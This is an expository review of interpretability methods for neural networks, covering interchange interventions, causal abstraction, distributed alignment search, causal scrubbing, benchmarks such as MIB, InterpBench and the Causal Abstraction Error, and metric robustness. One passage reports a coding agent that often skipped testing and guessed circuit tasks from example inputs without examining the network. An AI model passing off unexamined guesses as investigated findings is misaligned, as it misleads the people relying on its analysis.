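Removal tests show that a component matters, but not what it represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and ablating one group of neurons ruins its answers. The group might hold the sum of the first two numbers, the third number, or a constant signal that later layers depend on. Removing it would ruin the answers in all three cases. To find out which, a researcher can replace the group's value with its value from a different run and check whether the answer changes as the proposed explanation predicts.

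Swapping internal values comes closer than decoding to testing what philosophers mean by representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. A decoder tests only the first condition, while a swap tests whether the system uses the information by deliberately making the state wrong. Suppose a network compares two faces with the same expression, and a researcher inserts the state from a run in which the expressions differed. If the network uses that state, it should now respond as if the two faces had different expressions.

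### Causal abstraction

Researchers can read all of a network's weights, so in one sense they already know every causal fact about it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that this knowledge doesn't help anyone understand the network. Researchers want a high-level model, a short causal description with named variables. Causal abstraction is a condition for such a description to be true of the network.

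The researcher needs a translation from the network's internal states to the values of the named variables. There are then two ways to predict what a change will do. The researcher can change something inside the network, run it and translate the result. Or the researcher can translate the change first, make it in the high-level model and run that instead. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes lead to the same result for every permitted change. In symbols:

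τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)), for every permitted intervention i

L is the network and H is the high-level model. Run returns the values of all variables, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

In the simplest case, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network by hand that receives two pairs of numbers and reports whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. Both neurons are zero if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The variable "the first pair is equal" therefore corresponds to these two neurons together, and we translate their values into the variable's value by checking whether they are the same.

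### One swap, worked through

Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds a, b and c in two steps, first s = a + b and then s + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), s is 9 and the output is 15. An interchange intervention runs the base input but sets s to 9, its value on the source input. The high-level model then outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

The researcher now makes the same change in the network. They run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at the place where s is supposed to be. They then run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the activation there with the saved one, and let the later layers finish. An output of 12 supports the explanation. If the output stays at 6, the activation makes no difference here, or other components compensate for the change. An output of 15 suggests that the activation already contains the final answer.

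However, 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. A network that added b and c first would also return 12 if the activation held b + c, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A different source input separates the two explanations:

| What the activation really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| The final answer | 15 | 19 |
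| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

So researchers run many trials with different pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network and the high-level model agree:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [network's output after swap j = high-level model's output after swap j]

The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the sum runs over all N trials. If the outputs match in 870 of 1,000 trials, IIA is 0.87.

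The score depends on the choice of pairs. If s is the same for the base and source inputs in half of the trials, the correct output doesn't change in those trials, and swapping an activation that has no effect still scores 50%. IIA also compares only outputs, so a high-level model can score well even if it contains invented steps, as long as they never affect the answer. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel et al., 2026) notes that even a perfect IIA doesn't prove causal abstraction, and proposes a stricter measure, the Causal Abstraction Error.

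### Finding a variable that many neurons share

Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own separate neurons. Suppose two neurons have the activations n₁ = s + 2c and n₂ = 2s − c, and a later layer computes (3n₁ + n₂)/5, which equals s + c. The activations are (9, 3) on the base input and (21, 12) on the source input. Swapping n₁ alone gives an output of 13.2, and swapping n₂ alone gives 7.8. Neither swap gives 12, the output when only s is replaced, because each neuron's activation depends on both s and c.

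But the two activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a plane. Changing s always moves the point along the direction (1, 2), and changing c moves it at right angles to that direction. If a researcher swaps only the component along (1, 2), the activations become (15, 15) and the output is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions by training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions to assign to the variable, then starts from an arbitrary rotation of the activation space. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates the activations from both runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. The high-level model's output under the same swap is used as the correct answer.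 Training adjusts the rotation to make this answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained to compare pairs, in which researchers could not match the steps of the algorithm to groups of whole neurons but could match them after a rotation.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also swaps activations, but the swaps should leave the network's performance unchanged. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which internal values matter and what they depend on, then swaps everything that should be safe to swap if the hypothesis is true. Components that the hypothesis leaves out get activations from random inputs. For example, if the hypothesis is that an activation holds only s, the researcher can replace it in the run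 on (1, 2, 3) with the activation from (2, 1, 50), where s is also 3. The output should stay at 6, but if the activation also carries c, it changes to 53.

Causal scrubbing also treats each path through the network separately. If a component feeds two later ones, each can receive that component's value from a different input. This permits more combinations than ordinary swaps, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

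Geiger and colleagues describe both kinds of test using the theory of causal abstraction, but the tests can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose an activation holds only s, and a researcher claims that it holds a, b and c separately. An interchange intervention with the source (4, 5, 6) shows that the claim is wrong, because the output should be 15 if the claim is true, and the network returns 12. The claim passes causal scrubbing, because that test only allows replacements from inputs with the same a, b and c, which leave the activation unchanged.

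Causal scrubbing is stricter than IIA about omissions. Suppose an explanation gives the right location for s but leaves out the component that carries c. IIA can still be perfect, because that component runs normally on the base input in every trial. In causal scrubbing, the component gets values from random inputs, which makes the answers wrong. However, causal scrubbing usually compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas IIA checks each trial separately.

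### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

A swap can change other variables besides the intended one. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests for this with facts about things such as cities. Suppose a researcher claims to have found where a model stores a city's country, and swaps in the value for Tokyo while the model processes a prompt about Paris. If the researcher has isolated the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

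RAVEL scores the two requirements separately:

- **Cause:** the share of trials in which a question about the swapped attribute gets the source city's answer.
- **Isolation:** the share of trials in which a question about another attribute keeps its original answer.

The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. A method with a cause score of 0.9 and an isolation score of 0.4 gets 0.65. Swapping the model's whole internal state would change every attribute, so it would score high on cause and low on isolation. A swap with no effect would do the reverse. Both would score near 0.5 overall, so a method that scores 0.55 is barely better than either.

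### Results on the shared benchmark

MIB's track for individual variables applies IIA to most of the tasks from its circuit track and adds RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Half of those questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so a single IIA score weights cause and isolation equally.

For two-digit addition, the high-level model contains a variable for carrying the one. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the base input is 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The source question can have its correct option in a different position and use different letters.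 Swapping in the source's position should then produce the letter at that position in the base question, while swapping in the source's answer should produce the letter from the source question.

The benchmark compares DAS with methods that don't learn directions for a particular variable. One of these leaves the activation as it is and learns which neurons to swap. Another first converts the activation into SAE features and learns which of those to swap. The simplest swaps the whole activation. These are some of the IIA scores in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

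| What the method swaps | Position of answer, colour questions (Llama) | Position of answer, easy science (Gemma) | Carrying the one (Llama) | City's continent (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 54 (65) | 75 (85) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 47 (58) | 66 (71) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 35 (45) | 48 (62) |

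DAS does best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the high-level model, and it trains on the same measure that the benchmark reports. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since the same procedure selects both. SAE features generally do no better than neurons, and often do worse. This is a poor result for a technique meant to turn activations into more meaningful units, but the comparison covers only variables that researchers had specified in advance and two publicly available sets of SAEs.

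DAS doesn't score higher in every comparison. For the final answer to a multiple-choice question, swapping the whole activation reaches 100% in the best layer for both Gemma and Llama. By that stage the activation may contain little except the answer, so DAS has nothing to separate it from. The averages across layers are more informative here.

No method found the carry variable in Gemma. Scores averaged 29% to 33% across layers and reached only 35% to 44% in the best layers, which Mueller and colleagues consider no better than chance. They suggest that the models may lack this variable or store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. The benchmark also leaves out every example on which the model gets the base or source question wrong, so the scores describe how models reach correct answers and may not apply to their mistakes.

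In the 2025 competition based on MIB, one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track. They extended DAS with non-linear functions, which can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. One version passes the features through a simple curve (tanh). The other also adds a small neural network, which the team used only during training. Arad and colleagues report these average IIA scores for Llama, in percent:

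| Method | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Position of answer, colour questions | Carrying the one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with a simple curve | 84 | 70 | 72 | not reported | 53 |
| DAS with an extra network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | not reported |

The improvement is clear for cities, small for the colour questions and absent for addition. For cities, adding the extra network to the simple curve didn't help, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a very powerful map. Arad and colleagues still want more checks, because a flexible enough map may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

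### Mapping almost any network to almost any algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of how a translation can supply a step that the system doesn't perform. One circuit compares two pairs of objects by checking whether each pair match and then comparing the results. Another circuit computes the final answer in a single step from all four objects and separately records whether the first pair match. It never checks the second pair alone. But if the final answer is "yes" and the first pair match, the second pair must match too. A translation can therefore combine the two recorded values to work out whether the second pair match, so by the formal definition this circuit also carries out the first circuit's algorithm.

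Sutter and colleagues proved a far more general result. Under a few assumptions, if the translation can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. They use the version of causal abstraction that researchers test in practice, with values taken from real runs. They assume that the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do, that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can be set to produce any possible answer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

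The result holds because each layer retains the whole input, so an unlimited map can recover that input from the activations. The map can then perform all of the algorithm's computation itself, finding the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and writing in activations that produce it.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but not that training can find one, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and tested it on a small network that compares pairs. With the rotation, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With the reversible network, this drop disappeared, and IIA reached over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

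The same result held for Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect-object task. Models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn this task, yet the flexible map could align them with an algorithm for it. The alignment was perfect in untrained models of every size. In the model with 410 million parameters, IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to master the task around step 3,000.

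Flexible maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for comparing pairs stores the first object and computes the answer from it, and IIA for this algorithm stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their map, because other tests suggested that the network does retain the first object. IIA was also low when they tested the indirect-object map on names that were not in its training data.

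The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an older version of this problem when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects carry out almost any computation. Others replied that a genuine computation must also have the right causal structure, but the theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if there are no limits on the translation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the definition. In their view, a researcher could in principle use even a contrived translation to control the network, and that is enough for the network to count as carrying out the algorithm in a minimal sense. They deny that every such translation gives a good explanation, since people usually want to know what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried. On this view, a high IIA can't show by itself that an explanation is good.

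### Restricting the mapping

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. Some evidence favours this restriction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability, while the most flexible map scored near 100% from the start. They admit they can't turn this into a formal argument for linear maps. IIA with a linear map was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so linear maps may also be solving part of the task themselves.

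Linear maps can also miss variables that are there. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store the identity of each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, and no rotation separates the two. It's unclear how much this matters for large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that such a model represents non-linearly, while Sutter and colleagues cite what they call strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. So if DAS fails to find the carry in an addition task, the model may still compute it.

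*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the choice further, to linear maps that never lengthen the activation vector. This rules out maps that work by amplifying a weak signal. But several maps can still connect the same network to the same high-level model, and the restriction doesn't determine which one is right.

Another restriction concerns which features a map may combine. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) considers representations in which each block of features stands for one concept, and asks how a researcher can rewrite the features without spoiling the explanation. Suppose two features, each 0 or 1, stand for two concepts, and a researcher replaces the first feature with a record of whether the two differ. The new pair contains the same information, but the first concept now depends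 on both features. Setting that concept to 0 therefore means copying the second feature into the first, rather than setting one feature to a fixed value.

Zaghw and colleagues prove that only one kind of rewriting preserves every explanation built on the blocks. A researcher can reversibly recode the features within each block and then move features to new positions, as long as the record of which features belong to which concept is updated to match. Any other rewriting breaks at least one explanation, though it may preserve others. The result implies that researchers should swap whole blocks instead of single features inside them. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the blocks, and it assumes that the original explanation was correct.

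Researchers could also weigh IIA against the complexity of the map. The same trade-off came up earlier for decoders, because a powerful decoder can memorise a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate, such as measuring how much a decoder can memorise or penalising it for the length of its description. None became standard, and no one has a principled rule for how much complexity a given IIA justifies.

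Another approach leaves the map unchanged and tests it on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard favour this, and they cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Such a test can detect a bad map, but only if the new inputs differ in the right way. The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues did well on new examples that resembled the training data and failed only when the names changed. Nobody has established how different the test inputs need to be. A check that takes less work is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If IIA is just as high there, the trained network's high IIA is not evidence that it learned the algorithm.

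## Checking the metrics on systems whose workings are known

Researchers know the correct result in advance for an untrained network, but they can test their metrics more thoroughly on systems they understand completely.

### Neuroscience's tools on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit is built from adders, the adders from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall)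 as the chip's behaviours.

They first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether it still drew the first frame of each game. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, damaging any of 200 others stopped two, and damaging any of another 186 stopped exactly one. With the other two games as controls, each of those 186 transistors would score a perfect 1 for both necessity and specificity. But each transistor does a small part of some general job, such as adding two digits, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

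Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds results, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. A method that compressed all the activity into six patterns recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

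The tools found some true facts but did not reveal the cycle of fetching, decoding and calculating, or the hierarchy of parts that carries it out. The choice of behaviours made the test harder, because each game uses many functions of the chip at once and the simulation covered only the start of each game. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They recommend that neuroscientists try new methods on systems like this one before trusting them on brains.

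### Networks with a built-in answer

Researchers can also build neural networks that follow a known procedure. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models.

One program that Tracr compiles into a transformer computes, at each position in a text, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr lists these operations and the values each can take, and translates them one by one. Operations on single positions, such as the marking, become feed-forward blocks, and operations that combine positions, such as the averaging, become attention heads. Tracr then orders these components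 so that each runs after those it depends on, and writes out the weights. The finished network has 14 internal dimensions, one of which holds only the mark and another only the running share. An interpretability method is wrong about this network if it places the averaging anywhere other than in the attention head that Tracr built for it.

Compiled networks differ from ordinarily trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals (1 would mean they pointed the same way). It had started to store each item's target position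 as a single number instead of using a separate slot for each position, so the original program no longer described the network exactly.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train networks to follow a given circuit instead of compiling them. Training penalises a network in three cases:

- It gives a wrong answer.
- A swap of values inside the circuit changes its output differently from the same swap in the high-level model.
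- A swap of values outside the circuit changes its output at all.

Earlier versions of this training lacked the third penalty, so a network could pass every swap test inside the circuit while components outside it did part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues found such components in networks trained that way. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result in 100% of validation trials. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

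With these networks, researchers can check whether a method finds the right circuit. On the 16 main networks, ACDC, which prunes connections that have little effect on the output, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) with averaged slopes came close to ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly, even though it had scored well on the indirect-object task in the MIB benchmark. MIB only measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so a method could score well there with a circuit the network doesn't use. Alternatively, the results may differ because the two benchmarks use very different networks.

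### Does a result on a built network carry over?

Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that their networks are realistic. For 11 tasks, they ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and compared the resulting accuracy with that of ordinarily trained networks. Their own networks matched the ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks did. But their networks are still tiny; the one for the indirect-object task has six layers with four attention heads each. Each network also does only one task, so it has too few features to test how well a method works when many features share the same dimensions. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for compiled networks and call evaluations on them "a minimum bar". A method that fails on a simple, fully known network is unlikely to work on a large language model, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will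 work on one.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, objects to testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. And if they test only on systems with tidy mechanisms, they will end up with methods that find tidy mechanisms. Lindsay prefers ordinary trained networks, which also resemble brains more than a microprocessor does. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then test the hypothesis with new experiments.

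This avoids the bias, but it relies on experiments that can expose a wrong hypothesis, and many can't. In the network that added three numbers, for example, one swap gave the same output whether the activation held a + b or b + c. Researchers have to try experiments on hypotheses already known to be wrong to learn which ones expose the error.

### Ten systems with true and broken explanations

Méloux and colleagues did this in July 2026 with ten simulated systems, most of them not neural networks. For each they wrote a correct high-level explanation, a translation between the two levels, and several broken versions. These are five of the systems:

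| System | Correct explanation | One way they broke it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 gas particles | The ideal gas law | Gave temperature the wrong exponent |
| Individual predators and prey | Standard equations for the two populations | Made prey reproduce 1.5 times as fast in the equations |
| Genes in a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Pointed to cells that are not neighbours |
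| A transformer compiled with Tracr | A program that ranks three numbers | Reversed the comparison |
| The MOS 6502 chip | The chip's instruction set | Fixed one bit of the accumulator at 0 |

The other five are two models of heat flow, a magnet and two small electronic circuits.

They then tried more than thirty metrics from four families. Observational metrics compare the outputs of the system and the explanation on ordinary inputs. Functional metrics compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic metrics measure what information the internal states contain, for example by training a decoder on them. Causal metrics change values inside the system and check whether the explanation predicts the effect. With errors rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, a good metric should give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one at least 0.15.

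Metrics based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct explanations from incorrect ones. Several functional and information-theoretic metrics gave high errors even to correct explanations, because they were sensitive to details of the data unrelated to the mechanism. Observational metrics have a more basic problem, since two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

Five of the metrics compare whole trajectories, meaning a system's course over time. One averages the squared gap between the actual and predicted trajectories at each step. Another, dynamic time warping, first stretches or compresses time to line them up, so an explanation can score well even if it predicts the right events at the wrong moments. Of the other three, one compares how strongly each state depends on earlier ones, one compares which rhythms dominate, and one measures how well the explanation's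 equations predict the next change. These metrics make sense only for systems that change over time, and Méloux and colleagues implemented them only for the predator-prey system. They left these metrics out of the main comparison because of this limited coverage. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well anyone can score the timing in an explanation.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

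The new metric in the benchmark, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), turns the definition of causal abstraction into a procedure:

1. Pick one or more variables of the high-level model at random and set them to random values.
2. Choose an internal state of the real system that translates into those values. If there are several, pick one at random.
3. In some trials, also overwrite the variables that the explanation leaves out with random noise. Nothing changes in the high-level model, because the explanation treats these variables as irrelevant.
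4. Run both, translate the system's result into high-level terms, and measure the distance between the two results.
5. Average the distances over all trials.

CAE = average over trials of D(high-level model's result, translated result of the system)

D is a distance measure, such as the squared difference. A CAE of 0 means that the results matched in every trial. A second version of the metric starts from a random change in the real system and translates it upwards.

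Suppose a system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. A broken explanation gives m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. For x = 3, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, but z is 9 in both. The outputs match for every input, so no observational metric can detect the error. If a researcher sets m to 12 in both, the system returns 15 and the explanation returns 11. If the metric sums squared differences, this trial adds 16.

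Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) misses this error. Suppose the researcher swaps in the value of m from a run with x = 6. That value is 12 in the system and 18 in the explanation, but both return 15 because the explanation's second mistake cancels its first.

CAE also measures how wrong an explanation is. In a thin gas, where particles rarely interact, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023 when used to predict pressure from volume and temperature. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of the particles, had an error of 0.014. As the gas became denser, the ideal gas law failed first, and both failed almost completely above a density of 0.45 in the simulation's units. When the researchers changed the exponent of temperature in the ideal gas law from 1 to 0.5, the error rose to about 0.7. Small differences in error are less informative, since each score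 came from only ten samples and the ideal gas law scored slightly better than the van der Waals equation at predicting volume or temperature in the thin gas.

Méloux and colleagues prove that when explanations are stacked in levels, the total error is at most the sum of the errors between adjacent levels, given a suitable choice of D and matching interventions at each level. For example, if a gate-level description of a chip has an error of 0.03 against the transistors, and the instruction set has an error of 0.05 against the gates, the instruction set's error against the transistors is at most 0.08.

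### Six subtle mistakes

The researchers also built six small test cases, each with one mistake that is easy to miss. They scored the correct and the broken explanation 100 times and counted a mistake as caught if a statistical test found a difference between the two sets of scores.

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without step 3 | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignores a resource that affects the final number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
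| 2. Ignores a hidden backup path | missed | missed | caught |
| 3. Gives a wrong intermediate value and corrects for it later | missed | caught | caught |
| 4. Claims that a side effect is a step towards the output | caught | caught | caught |
| 5. Is wrong only about a state that never occurs naturally | caught | caught | caught |
| 6. Leaves out a real intermediate step and links the input directly to the output | missed | caught | caught |

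No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric caught the mistakes consistently.

The second case shows why step 3 matters. The output y is 1 if m is 1, or if exactly one of two variables, a and b, is 1. Normally a and b are equal, so y equals m, and an explanation that leaves out a and b looks perfect. Setting both to 0 or both to 1 doesn't reveal their effect either. This backup path shows up only if the researcher changes a and b independently, as random noise sometimes does.

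Méloux and colleagues report two results for IIA that are the opposite of what its definition suggests, and they don't explain why. In case 6, swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's, so IIA should catch the mistake. In case 5, a swap that copies values from ordinary runs should never produce the state in question, so IIA should miss the mistake. IIA's total of two may therefore depend on how Méloux and colleagues programmed the swaps, though its failure in the first three cases follows from how it works.

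CAE's perfect record should also be treated with some caution, because the same researchers designed the metric and the six cases, and two of the cases require exactly the test that CAE adds. The ten larger systems provide little further evidence for step 3, because in most of them the explanation leaves out no variables that the test could disturb. Step 3 also made the broken explanation in case 5 harder to detect. The noise it added sometimes pushed the system into the unusual states even when the explanation was correct, which raised the correct explanation's error.

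### The cost of finding rare errors

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell the correct explanation from the broken one nearly every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisy. These broken explanations failed often, however, and one that fails only in rare cases takes more interventions to detect.

Méloux and colleagues measured this with compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which it then ranked highest instead of lowest. In a list of ℓ different numbers in random order, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. They calculated that detecting the mistake with 95% probability should take about 2.5ℓ interventions, and the measurements for lists of 2 to 15 numbers matched this estimate. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the mistake was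 and little on the size of the transformer.

The general rule follows from basic probability. If an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of the trials, the chance of seeing no error in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, a researcher needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

| Share of trials in which the explanation is wrong | Interventions needed to see an error with 95% probability |
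|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With 30 interventions, an explanation that is wrong on 1% of them has a 74% chance of showing no error. Noisy systems require more interventions than these calculations suggest, because even a correct explanation produces small mismatches. The researcher then has to compare averages and can't reject an explanation after a single mismatch. The fraction p is the error rate among the interventions the researcher samples, so the test will probably miss a mistake that is common in everyday use but rare among random interventions.

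### Limits of the benchmark

CAE scores an explanation and a translation chosen in advance. It can't rule out a contrived translation that itself performs the computation the explanation attributes to the system, a problem that Sutter and colleagues raised for causal abstraction in general. Méloux and colleagues say that three features of their method reduce this risk but don't remove it. Each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable, step 3 tests the leftover variables, and changing several variables at once can expose interactions that single changes miss. They also acknowledge that other choices of systems and broken explanations would be defensible, and that all their high-level models are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't test explanations that involve chance.

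These results do not apply directly to language models. The only neural network among the ten systems is a compiled one that ranks three numbers, and the researchers wrote every translation by hand. Nobody knows the right translation for a trained language model, so a high CAE could mean that the explanation is wrong or that only the translation is wrong.

### Scoring what an explanation says

The built networks described so far test whether a method finds the right components or whether a formal model fits. Researchers also want to know in plain words what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, provide a benchmark for such descriptions. It covers 163 components from 84 InterpBench circuits, with correct descriptions taken from the original programs. Agents are given the circuit's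 location and scored only on their explanations. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object circuit because language models may have memorized it from published papers.

The agent examines one component at a time. It records the component's activations, proposes what the component does, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three rounds in total. It then assigns each component one of five general roles, describes its function in a sentence, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. On a sample of 17 components, their grades agreed well with those of human judges.

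| Model running the agent | Correct role | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The scores for roles are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and an agent that always named it would score 0.44. The agents found it much harder to describe what a component does in its particular circuit. On the sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always proposed a description that fitted their observations, but they had trouble testing it. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code for weaker tests.

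A correct description also doesn't show that the agent tested it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the circuit's task as often as their own agent did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four others it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

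The researchers also tried their agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model. The circuit has ten components, including some that look important but have little causal effect. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had written the best explanations on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook signals that merely correlated with the answer for causes of it. One circuit is too little evidence to rank the models, but in this case Gemini's good scores on built networks did not carry over to a trained one.

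## How far a causal score can be trusted

For an ordinary trained network, researchers have no known correct answer to check a causal score against. They can still test how much the score changes when they run the experiment slightly differently, and whether a network that can't do the task scores just as well.

### The choices behind one number

"Ablate everything outside the circuit" sounds like a complete instruction, but it leaves a lot open. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

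| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, attention heads, neurons, SAE features |
| What the ablation changes | A component's whole output, one connection, or one path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the value from another input |
| Positions in the text | All of them, or only certain words |
| Direction | Spoil a normal run, or repair a spoiled one |
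| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Like the choice of counterfactual, the value that replaces an activation changes what the circuit has to do. An average over many indirect-object sentences still contains the information that a name comes next, so the circuit has to work this out only if the researcher replaces activations with zeros.

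The direction of patching also matters. In MIB's test, all connections outside the circuit take counterfactual values, so information about the original prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If a researcher instead runs the counterfactual prompt and pastes in the circuit's activations from the original prompt, that information can also spread through connections outside the circuit, and the circuit's score then includes their effects.

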